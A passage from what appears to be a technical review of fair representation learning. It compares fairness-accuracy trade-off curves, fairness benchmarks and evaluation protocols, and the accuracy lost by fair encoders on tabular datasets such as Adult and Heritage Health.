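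Dehdashtian and colleagues also placed over 1,000 pre-trained image models on these plots. About 100 were CLIP models, which match images to text and needed no training on the task. All of these were far from the data-space curve on CelebA. For the more than 900 others, they trained a logistic regression on each model's features. The most accurate reached the curve on CelebA, but only where unfairness was high, with demographic parity gaps above 20 percentage points. On FairFace, a few models passed the curve. They suggest that these models were trained on much larger collections of images, which would put them in the region that requires additional data.

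Another explanation is that the estimated curve was too low. U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the optimum, and Dehdashtian and colleagues say that both curves are probably suboptimal. But they also used all the available data without setting aside a test set, which can make the curve too optimistic. The curves are useful for spotting large shortfalls, but a difference of a point or two from them means little.

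### Computing the curve from probabilities

One can also estimate the limit without training an encoder. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) proves that the search for the best representation can be restricted to those in which each value of Z comes from at most one kind of record per group. The problem is then to decide which kinds of record to merge.

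Suppose two kinds of applicant, one from each group, are equally common, and their chances of repaying are 90% and 30%. If the bank can tell them apart, it approves the first and rejects the second, with an average error of 20%. If they share a representation, their average chance of repaying is 60%, so the bank approves them all and the error rises to 40%. Merging applicants with chances of 90% and 70% would not increase the error, because the bank would approve both anyway.

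The method, MIFPO, first trains a classifier for each group and adjusts its outputs to match observed frequencies. It sorts people into bins by their estimated chance of a positive label, then uses an optimisation program to look for the merges that give the lowest error at each permitted gap. On three standard datasets, fair normalizing flows had higher error than MIFPO's curve and couldn't produce the full range of gaps. The solver doesn't guarantee the best possible solution, so the lowest achievable error could be lower than the curve shows.

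Kozdoba and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to classifiers when there is a single known task, in line with Agarwal and Deshpande's result. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) explains why one benchmark can apply to so many methods. Group-specific thresholds, like those that Zeng and colleagues derived, are optimal under a broad class of fairness measures. The curve depends on the population and on how one values accuracy and fairness, but not on whether a method changes the data, the training or the final decisions. Finding it requires only the distribution of people's probabilities of a positive label within each group. Under some fairness measures, the optimal rule has an upper threshold and so prefers people with lower probabilities. A search limited to minimum thresholds would miss this rule.

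The soft-label method of Sharma and colleagues uses the same fact. They tested it on Adult, synthetic data and images that many people had labelled, and compared it with MIFPO and three algorithms for training fair classifiers. The three algorithms again had higher error than the method's estimated curve, which also varied least over five runs. MIFPO's curve was usually even lower. Sharma and colleagues argue that MIFPO solves a substitute problem, so comparisons with it may always show a large shortfall. Kozdoba and colleagues' proof implies that exact versions of the two curves would coincide under demographic parity, so the difference may come from binning and from fitting a limited sample.

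Sample size seriously limits all these estimates. Sharma and colleagues' general guarantee requires about 860,000 soft labels in the test portion alone to estimate the error rate to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough in practice, but the Adult dataset has fewer than 50,000 records. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) derive limits on how far a model built from limited data can fall short of any point on the true curve. They find that the shortfall affects groups unequally, and they calculate how many people to sample from each group.

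Each of these curves is defined for a known task. In the two-coin example, the best attainable curve for each team shows no loss, yet no single representation that hides the group can serve both teams without error. When a task-agnostic encoder falls below the curve for one task, part of the shortfall may therefore come from having to serve the other tasks, and better training would not remove that part. MIFPO can't yet measure it, because the method handles only labels with a few possible values, and Kozdoba and colleagues leave handling several tasks at once to future work.

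## Which evaluation protocols make methods comparable?

A trade-off curve ranks encoders only on the task it measures. If that task is the proxy task, the curve doesn't reveal the collapse that Pouget and colleagues warn about, in which an encoder passes on only the loan classifier's yes-or-no prediction. Such an encoder scores as well as one that also keeps the rest of the record.

Collapsing Z to a single bit also makes fairness easier to prove, because only four classifiers are possible: always yes, always no, copy the bit, or reverse it. The producer can check all four and give a tight limit on unfairness, which is much harder when Z has many values. Comparing methods on proxy-task accuracy and provable fairness therefore favours encoders that discard the rest of the record. Such an encoder is effectively a fair loan classifier, which the bureau could have trained directly. Pouget and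 colleagues found that most papers still rely mainly or entirely on the proxy task, and that those that go further commonly add a single transfer task per dataset.

### Testing on tasks the encoder never saw

Their benchmark, TransFair, scores each representation on several transfer tasks. They set four criteria for the data:

1. The dataset is large enough to train and test current models, and it has a proxy task and at least one transfer task.
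2. It has a customary sensitive attribute, and the unconstrained baseline has a demographic parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5 on each task. Below that range there is little unfairness to remove, and above it fairness may be out of reach at any useful accuracy.
3. At least one transfer task is roughly unrelated to the proxy task. The measure is the simple matching coefficient, the share of people who have the same label on both tasks.
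4. The unconstrained baseline is between 70% and 90% accurate, and more than 5 points better than the majority baseline.

Pouget and colleagues applied these criteria to two datasets. One covers 183,896 working Californians from the 2014 census survey, and the other, Heritage Health, has 218,415 records. The sensitive attribute is sex in the first and age (under or over 60) in the second. They trained classifiers on candidate tasks, discarded the tasks that failed a criterion, and kept four transfer tasks for each dataset.

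| Dataset | Task | Same label as the proxy task | Baseline's demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Income above $50,000 (proxy) | 100% | 0.065 |
| Census | Earnings above $70,000 | 86.3% | 0.066 |
| Census | Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 0.055 |
| Census | Over 20 minutes' travel to work | 59.3% | 0.066 |
| Census | Worked at least 50 weeks of the year | 54.5% | 0.054 |
| Health | Charlson index above zero (proxy) | 100% | 0.358 |
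| Health | Claims coded METAB3 | 70.3% | 0.394 |
| Health | Claims coded NEUMENT | 63.3% | 0.242 |
| Health | Claims coded ARTHSPIN | 61.9% | 0.174 |
| Health | Claims coded MSC2a3 | 50.0% | 0.201 |

These figures show how useful a collapsed representation would be. Suppose Z were a single bit that gave everyone's income class without error. Copying it would give 86.3% accuracy on the earnings task, which is better than the unconstrained baseline, but it would be useless on the weeks-worked task. About 36% of people have an income above $50,000 and 73% worked at least 50 weeks (assuming, as seems safe, that the first is the minority answer and the second the majority answer). Given the 54.5% agreement, about 88% of people with higher incomes and 64% of the others worked at least 50 weeks. Since most people in both income classes worked at least 50 weeks, the best prediction is the same for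 everyone, with or without the bit.

For the third criterion, Pouget and colleagues treat 50% agreement between two labels as independence, but this is only correct if at least one label is evenly split. With the proportions above, unrelated labels would agree for about 43% of people, so weeks worked and income are moderately related. The census half of TransFair may therefore have no task that is unrelated to its proxy task. A correlation coefficient would be a better measure than agreement.

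The second criterion excludes some tasks that matter. In the two-coin example, neither task has a gap between groups, so TransFair would reject both, even though hiding the group lowers accuracy by 50 points across the two tasks. The census tasks barely pass, with gaps of 0.054 to 0.066, so methods have little unfairness to remove. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two datasets, one fairness measure and one kind of downstream classifier, a neural network with a single hidden layer of 50 units.

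The transfer tasks showed differences between methods that had not appeared on the proxy tasks. FARE, the decision-tree encoder, did best overall on the proxy tasks, but sIPM-LFR, which penalizes the distance between groups, matched or slightly beat it on some transfer tasks. All the methods did worse on weakly related tasks. As a control, Pouget and colleagues trained FARE directly on each transfer task's labels, and it reached a reasonable trade-off on all of them. The poor results therefore came from the transfer, not from the difficulty of the tasks.

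### Giving every method the same information

Two methods' results can differ because one encoder is better or because its developers solved an easier problem. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) identify four ways in which the problem varies: the stage at which a method intervenes, how it divides people into groups, its definition of fairness, and whether it outputs decisions or scores. They built a benchmark that adjusts to each and ran ten methods on six datasets, with seven fairness definitions.

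The stage of intervention affects who must know S. A method that sets a separate approval threshold for each group needs every applicant's group at the moment of decision. Among encoders, fair normalizing flows also need it, but FARE does not. Whether the encoder knows S can matter more than the choice of method. In the earlier example with a single feature W, hiding the group lowered accuracy by 30 points when the encoder knew S and by 50 when it didn't. Cerrato and colleagues chose a different flow-based method for their comparison because it works on new people without S.

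Access to labels also varies, even between tests of the same method. In their main comparison, Pouget and colleagues trained CVIB, the compression method, with proxy labels and no reconstruction loss. Luo and colleagues trained it without task labels, but gave LAFTR, FCRL and FARE the labels of the first task. The CVIB results in the two papers therefore come from different encoders.

A software implementation can also differ from the published method. The 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues appears to assign people to prototypes at random, but Cerrato and colleagues found that the version in AIF360, a widely used fairness library, gives the same continuous output every time. Their audit counted this version among the deterministic encoders that leak S, but the original might have done better.

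The same predictions can get different unfairness scores depending on how people are divided into groups. Defrance and colleagues measure unfairness as the largest relative difference between any group's approval rate and the overall rate. For an unconstrained model on census data about public health coverage, the score was 0.046 with two groups, 0.17 when they checked several attributes separately and took the worst, and 0.48 with groups defined by intersections of attributes, such as older Black women. A paper that reports only the two-group score would make this model look ten times fairer than one that reports the score for intersections.

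Judging a method by its scores instead of its decisions can reverse the conclusion about it. In tests by Defrance and colleagues, Error Parity, which sets group-specific thresholds, matched the unconstrained model's accuracy of 78.8% on yes-or-no decisions with two groups. But its scores had an AUC of about 0.70, against 0.81 for the unconstrained model. The second test penalizes Error Parity for lacking good scores, which it isn't designed to produce.

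The choice of fairness definition creates a similar problem, because it favors methods that can optimize that definition. Methods that change the data before training had difficulty meeting the strictest limits on unfairness. Zemel and colleagues' encoder met them with more than two groups, but its AUC fell to 0.63. LAFTR reached good trade-offs on equal true positive rates, although the version in this benchmark could not optimize that measure directly.

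The test labels may be biased. Defrance and colleagues trained models on people's guesses about how 856 pupils would do at school, then tested them against both the guesses and the pupils' actual results. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results, where fairer models were also more accurate. A measured loss of accuracy can therefore come partly from a model not reproducing the prejudice in the labels. This evidence comes from one small dataset, and few others have both kinds of label.

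### Tuning, selection and noise

In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) collected the accuracies reported on Adult in five papers, including papers by Madras and colleagues, Zemel and colleagues, and Louizos and colleagues. The figures differed by up to 17 percentage points. The lowest was about 68%, which is worse than the accuracy of about 75% from predicting a low income for everyone. This spread is larger than most of the accuracy losses that researchers try to measure in such papers, and much of it comes from how each team prepared and split the data.

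For the Fair Fairness Benchmark, Han and colleagues standardized the data preparation and ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. They tested methods that build fairness into training, and LAFTR was the only one designed to learn a representation. Penalizing statistical dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute S gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness overall, although few papers had used this method as a baseline. Fairness varied more than accuracy during training, at least on tabular and image data. LAFTR's fairness was the most stable of the methods tested, but a generic adversarial method was so erratic that changing its fairness weight produced no consistent trade-off.

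Methods need equal tuning as well as equal data preparation to be comparable. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, criticize the Fair Fairness Benchmark for tuning too little and ABCFair for using fixed settings. They tuned every method, including a plain classifier, separately on each of seven image datasets, using over 10,000 hours of GPU time. Most fairness methods did not reliably beat the well-tuned plain classifier. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters, affected both accuracy and fairness, so using the same one for all methods may accidentally favour one of them. The study tested image classifiers rather than task-agnostic encoders, but the same problem arises whenever a paper compares its own carefully tuned method with older ones at their default settings.

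Tan and colleagues' results show why methods should not be evaluated on the data used to choose their settings. They looked for settings that made a model more accurate than the plain classifier in both groups. One method, DFR, met this standard on all seven validation sets but on only two of the seven test sets.

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, used a protocol that favours the methods even more. They trained about 3,000 models and reported the best test result for each measure separately, so a method's reported accuracy and fairness could come from different models. In the invented loan results from the previous section, this rule would give an accuracy of 85% and a gap of 0.04, although the encoder that reached 85% had a gap of 0.20 and the one with a gap of 0.04 reached only 77%. Reddy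 and colleagues chose the rule to show that bias remained even when results were reported as favourably as possible. It suits that purpose but can't measure how much accuracy is lost at a given level of fairness.

Repeating the whole procedure takes a lot of computation but is possible. Cerrato and colleagues split each of six datasets 15 times. For each split and each of eight methods, they tried 100 combinations of settings with three-fold cross-validation, which takes 300 fits, and then retrained the best combination at 11 fairness weights. That makes about 225,000 fits. As a shortcut, they chose the settings at a fairness weight of zero and kept them for every other weight. Different settings might have worked better at those weights, so some curves may look worse than necessary.

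In 2025, Luo and colleagues used a protocol closer to the task-agnostic setting. They trained each method on 20 randomly drawn training sets, applied the 20 encoders to every downstream task, and used the same downstream models for all methods. They chose settings using only the first task, because a real producer has no labels for the others. Their downstream tasks include predicting S itself, so the same experiment measures both usefulness and leakage. They used only a few tasks, with two on each of two income datasets and three on Heritage Health.

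### The downstream model, the auditor and the test population

The choice of downstream classifier can change which encoder looks best. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several representations with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. A method that removes only linear correlation with S worked best with logistic regression. This is expected, because trees can use the nonlinear relationships that remain and a linear model can't. Testing only logistic regression would have made the method look better than it is.

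An auditor needs to try a wide range of models for the same reason. Cerrato and colleagues found that the eight methods had roughly equal trade-offs when judged by their decisions on the proxy task, yet the automated search recovered the sensitive attribute S from the deterministic ones. They suggest that a weak final classifier can produce fair decisions without a fair representation, because when S and Y are correlated, a model that predicts Y poorly also tends to treat the groups more alike. Reddy and colleagues had seen signs of this three years earlier, when they trained one classifier to recover S from each frozen network. In many cases it recovered S more accurately from the supposedly fair networks than from plain ones.

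Reddy and colleagues trained on unbalanced data but always tested on data with equal numbers of each group and label. Balanced test data makes training conditions easier to compare, but it changes the demographic parity gap. The loan classifier from the first section approves 90% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in one group, and 75% and 10% in the other. If half of each group would repay, it approves 55% of the first group and 42.5% of the second, a gap of 0.125. Its gap in the original population was 0.26.

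*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tested eight ways of reducing bias in language models' predictions on the Adult dataset. When the test set changed from balanced to random, the demographic parity gap rose by 138.4% on average, and two other measures of unfairness rose by 49.7% and 36.2%.

The way data is split into training and test sets affects the scores of representations in general. *TRL-Bench* (2026), which compares table encoders and does not address fairness, freezes every encoder and trains the same simple models on the output for 16 tasks. On a task of predicting which tables can be joined, scores were on average 0.212 lower when none of the test tables had appeared in training than when table pairs were split at random. A fair encoder tested on people it saw in training could similarly look better than it is.

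### Too few datasets

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted how often studies used each dataset. Adult was used most, 48 times, followed by German Credit with 37 and COMPAS, ProPublica's criminal justice data, with 30. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that most studies still test on one dataset at a time, usually one of these three.

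German Credit has only 1,000 records. When Han and colleagues trained a plain classifier on it ten times with different splits, the demographic parity gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, compared with 16.7 and 0.7 on Adult. A lucky split alone could make a method appear to halve the gap on German Credit, and Han and colleagues advise against using the dataset. They also found gaps of only 2.1 points for sex and 0.5 for race on the census task about public health coverage. Defrance and colleagues use this task for their main results, but they also cover age and combinations of attributes, where there is more unfairness to remove.

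In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) combined 44 datasets with different sensitive attributes to make 136 scenarios. They ran seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression five times on each scenario, producing 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and rankings changed considerably between scenarios. Many methods changed accuracy or fairness by 0.01 or less. Zemel and colleagues' encoder tended to rank well but sometimes failed to produce a usable result.

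Simson and colleagues also examined which properties of a dataset predict how well a method will do. All seven methods were affected by how easily S can be predicted from the other columns, while the base-rate gap was crucial for some methods and negligible for others. A benchmark made of similar datasets can therefore favour one type of method. For researchers who can't run all 136 scenarios, they selected sets of 5 and 22 on which the methods' results correlate as little as possible. The full collection is still geographically narrow, with nearly 60% of its datasets coming from the United States.

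### A protocol for task-agnostic encoders

None of these benchmarks avoids all the problems. In particular, the one that tests transfer tasks doesn't try to recover S.

| Benchmark | Methods | Datasets | Transfer tasks | Attempt to recover S from Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues | 5 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Cerrato and colleagues | 8 | 6 | No | Yes, by automated search |
| Defrance and colleagues | 10 | 6 | No | No |
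| Han and colleagues | 7 | 14 | No | No |
| Reddy and colleagues | 7 | 2 | No | Yes, with one classifier |
| Simson and colleagues | 7 | 44 | No | No |
| Tan and colleagues | 13 | 7 | No | No |

Their best features fit together into one protocol:

1. State who knows S and when, which labels the encoder receives, how people are divided into groups, and which software version runs. Compare methods only where these match. Otherwise an encoder can win because it had an easier problem.
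2. Train the plain classifier ten times on different splits of each candidate dataset. Leave out datasets whose gap is no larger than its variation between splits, because an apparent improvement there may be luck.
3. Use several dissimilar datasets, such as the set of five from Simson and colleagues, and add transfer tasks to those that have suitable columns. This prevents one familiar dataset from deciding the ranking.
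4. Include transfer tasks close to the proxy task, at least one unrelated to it, and one on which the plain classifier is already fair. The unrelated task exposes a collapsed representation, and the already fair task exposes accuracy lost for no gain in fairness.
5. Give every method, and the plain classifier, the same number of tuning attempts at each fairness weight. Choose settings on validation data, using only labels that the producer would have. Tuning on the transfer tasks would give the encoder information about tasks it is supposed not to know.
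6. Freeze the encoder, then train and test the downstream classifiers on people it has not seen, in their natural proportions. This avoids flattering results from familiar records or an artificially balanced population. A second test on another year or region is also worthwhile, because Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove fundamental limits on what these methods can achieve when training and test data share a distribution.
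7. Train at least a linear model, a tree-based model and a neural network on each task, and report the largest gap alongside each model's accuracy. An encoder that only defeats linear models will then not pass as fair.
8. Try to recover S with an automated search over many models, after rescaling Z, and compare the result with the same search on X. This catches encoders that are fair only towards the adversary that trained them.
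9. Repeat everything from the encoder's training onwards on at least five splits. Report accuracy at gaps fixed in advance, task by task, and mark which results come from the same encoder. Otherwise a method can combine the accuracy of one model with the fairness of another.
10. Where an encoder does badly on a transfer task, retrain it with that task's labels. If it then does well, the problem was the transfer and not the task.

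Testing one method on one dataset with five tasks, ten fairness weights and five splits requires 50 encoders, 50 audits and 750 downstream classifiers, before any tuning. The encoders that Pouget and colleagues tested took at most ten minutes each to train, so training 50 would take at most eight hours and 20 minutes. Tuning and auditing take more time, but Cerrato and colleagues completed their whole experiment in about a week on four computers without GPUs.

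## How large is the loss on tabular data?

On tabular data, published losses range from zero to about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Most were measured on the same task whose labels were used to train the encoder. Few experiments measure the loss on tasks not used to train the encoder, and the accuracies from the two most thorough appear only in charts.

### Ten medical conditions

Madras and colleagues ran the first detailed test in 2018, on the Heritage Health records. Each of their ten transfer tasks was to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim that year for one of the ten most common groups of medical conditions, out of 46. Each of these ten groups applied to between 9% and 60% of patients. The sensitive attribute was age, divided at 70.

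LAFTR was trained with a reconstruction loss and no proxy-task classifier, so nothing specifically rewarded the encoder for keeping information about the Charlson index. However, the adversary was given whether each patient's Charlson index was above zero, because the aim was to keep equalized odds gaps small.

The table shows the equalized odds gaps of three classifiers trained without fairness constraints. One was trained on the original records, one on the internal features of an ordinary network that predicts the Charlson index, and one on LAFTR's representation.

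| Claims code | Original records | Ordinary network's features | LAFTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| METAB3 | 0.510 | 0.579 | 0.439 |
| NEUMENT | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.199 |
| MSC2a3 | 0.362 | 0.370 | 0.281 |
| SKNAUT | 0.324 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.188 |
| MISCHRT | 0.217 | 0.213 | 0.095 |
| GIBLEED | 0.189 | 0.176 | 0.110 |
| RESPR4 | 0.181 | 0.160 | 0.051 |
| INFEC4 | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
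| TRAUMA | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.019 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks among the methods Madras and colleagues tested, which included two other fairness methods. The gap fell by more than half on NEUMENT but hardly changed on TRAUMA, where it was already tiny. Madras and colleagues report an average reduction of about 20%, but the average calculated from the figures for the ten tasks is 41%. Either reduction is better than the theory guarantees, because an adversary given Charlson labels limits the equalized odds gap only for the Charlson task.

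Averaged over the ten tasks, LAFTR lost only marginally more accuracy than the other representations. But its representation still contained some information about age. A separate network predicted the age group correctly for 76.1% of patients from LAFTR's representation and 78.7% from the ordinary network's features. Always guessing the larger group would be correct for about 74%.

A stronger auditor might have found more. *Fair Normalizing Flows* later tested LAFTR on the Adult census data with two auditors. A network like the one used in training predicted sex with 72.1% accuracy, and a larger network reached 84.6%, compared with 50% by chance.

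Some of the ten tasks were also poor tests. Pouget and colleagues screened them for the TransFair benchmark, using a version of the data that divides age at 60, and only METAB3, NEUMENT, ARTHSPIN and MSC2a3 passed. LAFTR reduced the gap by an average of 30% on these four and 48% on the other six. Part of the larger reduction may have come from less useful predictions, because a classifier for a rare condition can predict "no claim" for almost everyone and have a small gap with few extra errors. Accuracies for each task would show whether this happened.

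### Two of the same tasks with reversible encoders

*Fair Normalizing Flows* repeated the transfer test in 2021 and reported accuracy for each task. Its reversible encoders, trained with the Charlson index as the proxy task, lowered the best adversary's score from 0.99 to 0.31. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 73.1% on METAB3 and stayed at 73.8% on MSC2a3.

A score of 0.31 on MSC2a3 still allows demographic parity gaps of up to 0.31, so this result doesn't establish that fairness there required no loss of accuracy. In Pouget and colleagues' version of the data, a classifier trained on the original records has a gap of 0.394 on METAB3 and 0.201 on MSC2a3. If the gaps were similar in the earlier experiment, the encoders had to make predictions fairer on METAB3, where accuracy fell, but could leave the gap on MSC2a3 unchanged.

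On the Charlson task itself, the same method reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by 3.9%. That loss may be a large share of what a classifier can learn, because Pouget and colleagues' unconstrained baseline beat a constant prediction by only 7.1 points on this task.

### Tasks unlike the proxy task

In their 2024 comparison, Pouget and colleagues trained FARE, sIPM-LFR, CVIB, FCRL and fair normalizing flows with proxy labels (income or the Charlson index) and no reconstruction loss. All five did reasonably well on the transfer tasks most like the proxy task (earnings in the census data and METAB3 in the health data) but markedly worse on those least like it (weeks worked and MSC2a3). On the weakly related health tasks, some of the learned representations even led to larger demographic parity gaps than the original records.

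A plausible reason is that the encoder discards the evidence a fairer classifier would have used. Suppose a certain claim depends mainly on an old injury, which is equally common at all ages, and slightly on general ill health, which is more common among older patients. A classifier trained on the original records relies on the injury, so it treats the age groups almost alike. An encoder trained on the Charlson index keeps information about general health and drops the injury.

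The claims classifier can then use only general health. If the representation marks 60% of older patients and 30% of younger ones as unwell, a classifier that copies that mark has a gap of 0.30 between the age groups. The encoder may have narrowed a much larger difference in health. The producer's promise that no gap exceeds 0.30 would still be true, but this user's predictions would have been fairer without the encoder.

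As a control, Pouget and colleagues trained FARE directly on each transfer task's labels. This version did reasonably well even on travel time to work and MSC2a3, where all five methods had done poorly. Its advantage over the version trained on proxy labels generally grew as the transfer task became less like the proxy task. This is the most direct evidence of what an encoder loses by training on a different task, although it comes from only one method.

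Replacing the proxy-task loss with a reconstruction loss helped FARE on tasks weakly related to the proxy task and hurt it on closely related ones. The change had less effect on sIPM-LFR and CVIB, which improved slightly on some tasks, such as weeks worked, but still produced inadequate representations for MSC2a3. FARE's improvement may not be due to the new loss alone, because the reconstruction version could have up to 12,800 leaves, compared with 200 for the original, and more leaves preserve more detail.

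Pouget and colleagues suggest that combining the two losses may often work better than choosing one. They did not test whether a combination could match an encoder trained on the right task.

### The same encoder with and without labels

Yamada, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Predictive Fair Representation Learning with Variational Autoencoders*, compared a task-agnostic encoder with a version that also learns from task labels. The task-agnostic one, FairDisCo, dates from 2022. It turns each record into eight numbers with some random noise, and trains by minimising

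L = reconstruction loss + KL + β Σₛ ∫ |p(z, s) − p(z)p(s)|² dz

The KL term keeps the distribution of Z close to a standard normal distribution. The last term, a form of distance covariance, measures the difference between how often each combination of z and s occurs and how often it would occur if z and s were independent. It is zero only if they are independent. Yamada and colleagues set β to 100,000.

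Their own version, PdFairDisCo, adds a multiple of the triplet loss:

max(‖zₐ − z₊‖ − ‖zₐ − z₋‖ + 1, 0)

Here zₐ represents one person, z₊ someone with the same label and z₋ someone with a different label. The loss is positive unless z₊ is closer to zₐ than z₋ is by at least 1, so training pulls people with the same label together.

Yamada and colleagues used sex as the sensitive attribute and random forests as the downstream classifiers. For comparison, they trained an autoencoder of the same design without the fairness penalty. The table's counts of people tested follow from how they split each dataset.

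| Task | Original records | Autoencoder without fairness | FairDisCo | PdFairDisCo | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 83.1% | 81.3% | 79.8% | 83.5% | about 2,200 |
| Default (credit cards) | 79.0% | 79.4% | 78.9% | 80.0% | 1,350 |
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 63.2% | about 325 |
| German Credit | 83.8% | 76.2% | 68.7% | 70.7% | 45 |
| Adult, age (unseen task) | 81.9% | – | 81.0% | 82.4% | about 2,200 |

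FairDisCo lost 3.3 points of accuracy on Adult income, but less than half of that loss came from fairness. Compressing the records into eight numbers lowered accuracy by 1.8 points without any fairness penalty, and adding the penalty lowered it by another 1.5. On COMPAS, compression lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and the penalty lowered it by another 4.4. A study that compares a fair encoder only with the original records attributes both losses to fairness.

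The loss on Adult is larger than it looks, because always predicting a low income is right about 76% of the time. FairDisCo lost almost half of the forest's advantage over that constant prediction. Losses can look even larger on balanced accuracy, where Shen and colleagues' fairest encoder scored 13 points lower than their reconstruction-only one.

FairDisCo's tiny loss on Default means little, because about 78% of the customers in that dataset did not default and the forest beat a constant prediction by only about a point. The 15-point loss on German Credit is also weak evidence, because the test set has only 45 people and each one accounts for 2.2 points of accuracy.

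PdFairDisCo did better than FairDisCo on all four datasets, and on Adult and Default it did slightly better than a forest trained on the original records. But its encoder learned from the labels of 70% of the people, while the downstream classifiers trained on about 10%, so this doesn't necessarily mean that fairness caused no loss of accuracy. If the forest also had only that 10%, it was a weak baseline. A neural network trained directly on the task with a fairness penalty, using labels from both parts, reached 84.5% accuracy on Adult, which is higher than the forest's.

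FairDisCo also shows that hiding the group does not ensure small equalized odds gaps, because independence from the group limits only demographic parity gaps. On Adult, a forest given its representation predicted sex with 64.6% accuracy, less than the 67% it would have scored by always predicting "male". The equalized odds gap for income was still 0.329, compared with 0.099 for the autoencoder without fairness, from whose representation sex could be predicted with 93.1% accuracy. PdFairDisCo hid sex about equally well and had an equalized odds gap of 0.066, so the large gap was avoidable on this task.

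For the unseen task, Yamada and colleagues trained PdFairDisCo with income labels and then predicted age. Predictions from FairDisCo were 0.9 points less accurate than predictions from the original records, and those from PdFairDisCo were 0.5 points more accurate. The equalized odds gap fell from 0.174 to 0.140 with FairDisCo and to 0.060 with PdFairDisCo. Zemel and colleagues ran almost the same test in 2013, and both tests have the same weakness, which is that age and income are related.

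Labels can matter more for simple linear encoders. De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025), in *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning*, compared Fair PCA, which uses no labels, with their own Fair PLS, which does. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises records by the weighted sums of columns that vary most from person to person, and Fair PCA additionally removes linear information about the group. Partial least squares (PLS) instead looks for sums that vary together with the label. Fair PLS chooses the column weights w that maximise

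Cov²(Xw, Y) − η Cov²(Xw, S)

where η is the fairness weight. On Adult, logistic regression reached 76.5% accuracy with Fair PCA and over 83% with Fair PLS. The Fair PCA result is barely better than a constant prediction. De-Diego and colleagues explain that such methods work badly when the label depends on something that varies little in the data, because PCA discards it as unimportant.

Other recent studies often reuse an encoder without changing the prediction target. In *Deep Fair Learning*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also penalize distance covariance and fit new classifiers to the finished representation, but those classifiers predict the original target. The three Alabama tasks in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* all predict income and differ only in the sensitive attribute. Luo and colleagues do change the target, for instance by adding age as a second task on Heritage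 Health.

### What predicts a large loss

Accuracy falls most when the label and the group are strongly correlated. *Fair Normalizing Flows* reports a small loss of accuracy on the Law School dataset and a large one on Crime, a dataset about communities, and attributes such large drops to this correlation. De-Diego and colleagues measured the squared covariance of the representation with the label and with the group on six datasets, first with no fairness weight and then with a weight of η = 10. Their results partly support this explanation.

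| Dataset | Covariance with the group divided by covariance with the label, at η = 0 | Label covariance lost at η = 10 | Group covariance lost at η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crimes | 1.07 | 76% | 98% |
| Law School | 0.83 | 95% | about 100% |
| German Credit | 0.48 | 8% | 86% |
| Adult | 0.42 | 37% | 99% |
| Diabetes | 0.22 | 14% | 97% |
| COMPAS | 0.14 | 35% | 91% |

The representation lost by far the most information about the label on the two datasets where it was most closely related to the group, compared with how closely it was related to the label. The other four datasets follow no clear order. These figures are rough, since the standard deviations are about half the averages. Covariance also measures only linear relationships, and losing it is not the same as losing accuracy. This may be why Law School shows such a large loss here when *Fair Normalizing Flows* found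 only a slight drop in accuracy, although the two studies may have prepared the dataset differently.

When proxy labels shape the encoder, as in TransFair, a new task's distance from the proxy task predicts the accuracy loss. This measure doesn't apply to an encoder trained without labels. For such an encoder, the risk of losing accuracy is greatest on tasks that depend on rare or barely varying details, because Fair PCA discards them and a reconstruction loss gives little incentive to keep them. A producer can't check the loss on a task nobody has thought of, but it can test whether the representation still predicts a few columns that record rare details in the original data.

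The strength of the fairness weight matters too, and its effect is far from proportional. On Crime, one of the encoders in *Fair Normalizing Flows* gave these results:

| Fairness weight | Best adversary's score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 85% |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 85% |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 69% |

Lowering the adversary's score from 1.00 to 0.53 reduced accuracy by 2 points, and lowering it by another 0.30 reduced accuracy by a further 14. Fair PLS showed a similar pattern on Adult. Raising η from 0 to 1 removed 65% of the covariance with the group and 10% of the covariance with the label. Raising it from 2 to 10 removed only another 14% of the original group covariance, but 18% of the original label covariance. De-Diego and colleagues therefore advise against values much above 1, though a producer whose regulator demands a very small gap may need them.

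## What does debiasing cost in pre-trained models?

A credit bureau can retrain a small encoder in minutes, but retraining a large pre-trained model is far more expensive. Many people also use the same large model for tasks its developer never hears about. The developer can build fairness into the original training, or keep the model as it is and edit the features it produces. However, users who have the model's weights can fine-tune it (continue training it on their own task), which may undo the correction.

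### Hiding whichever column the user names

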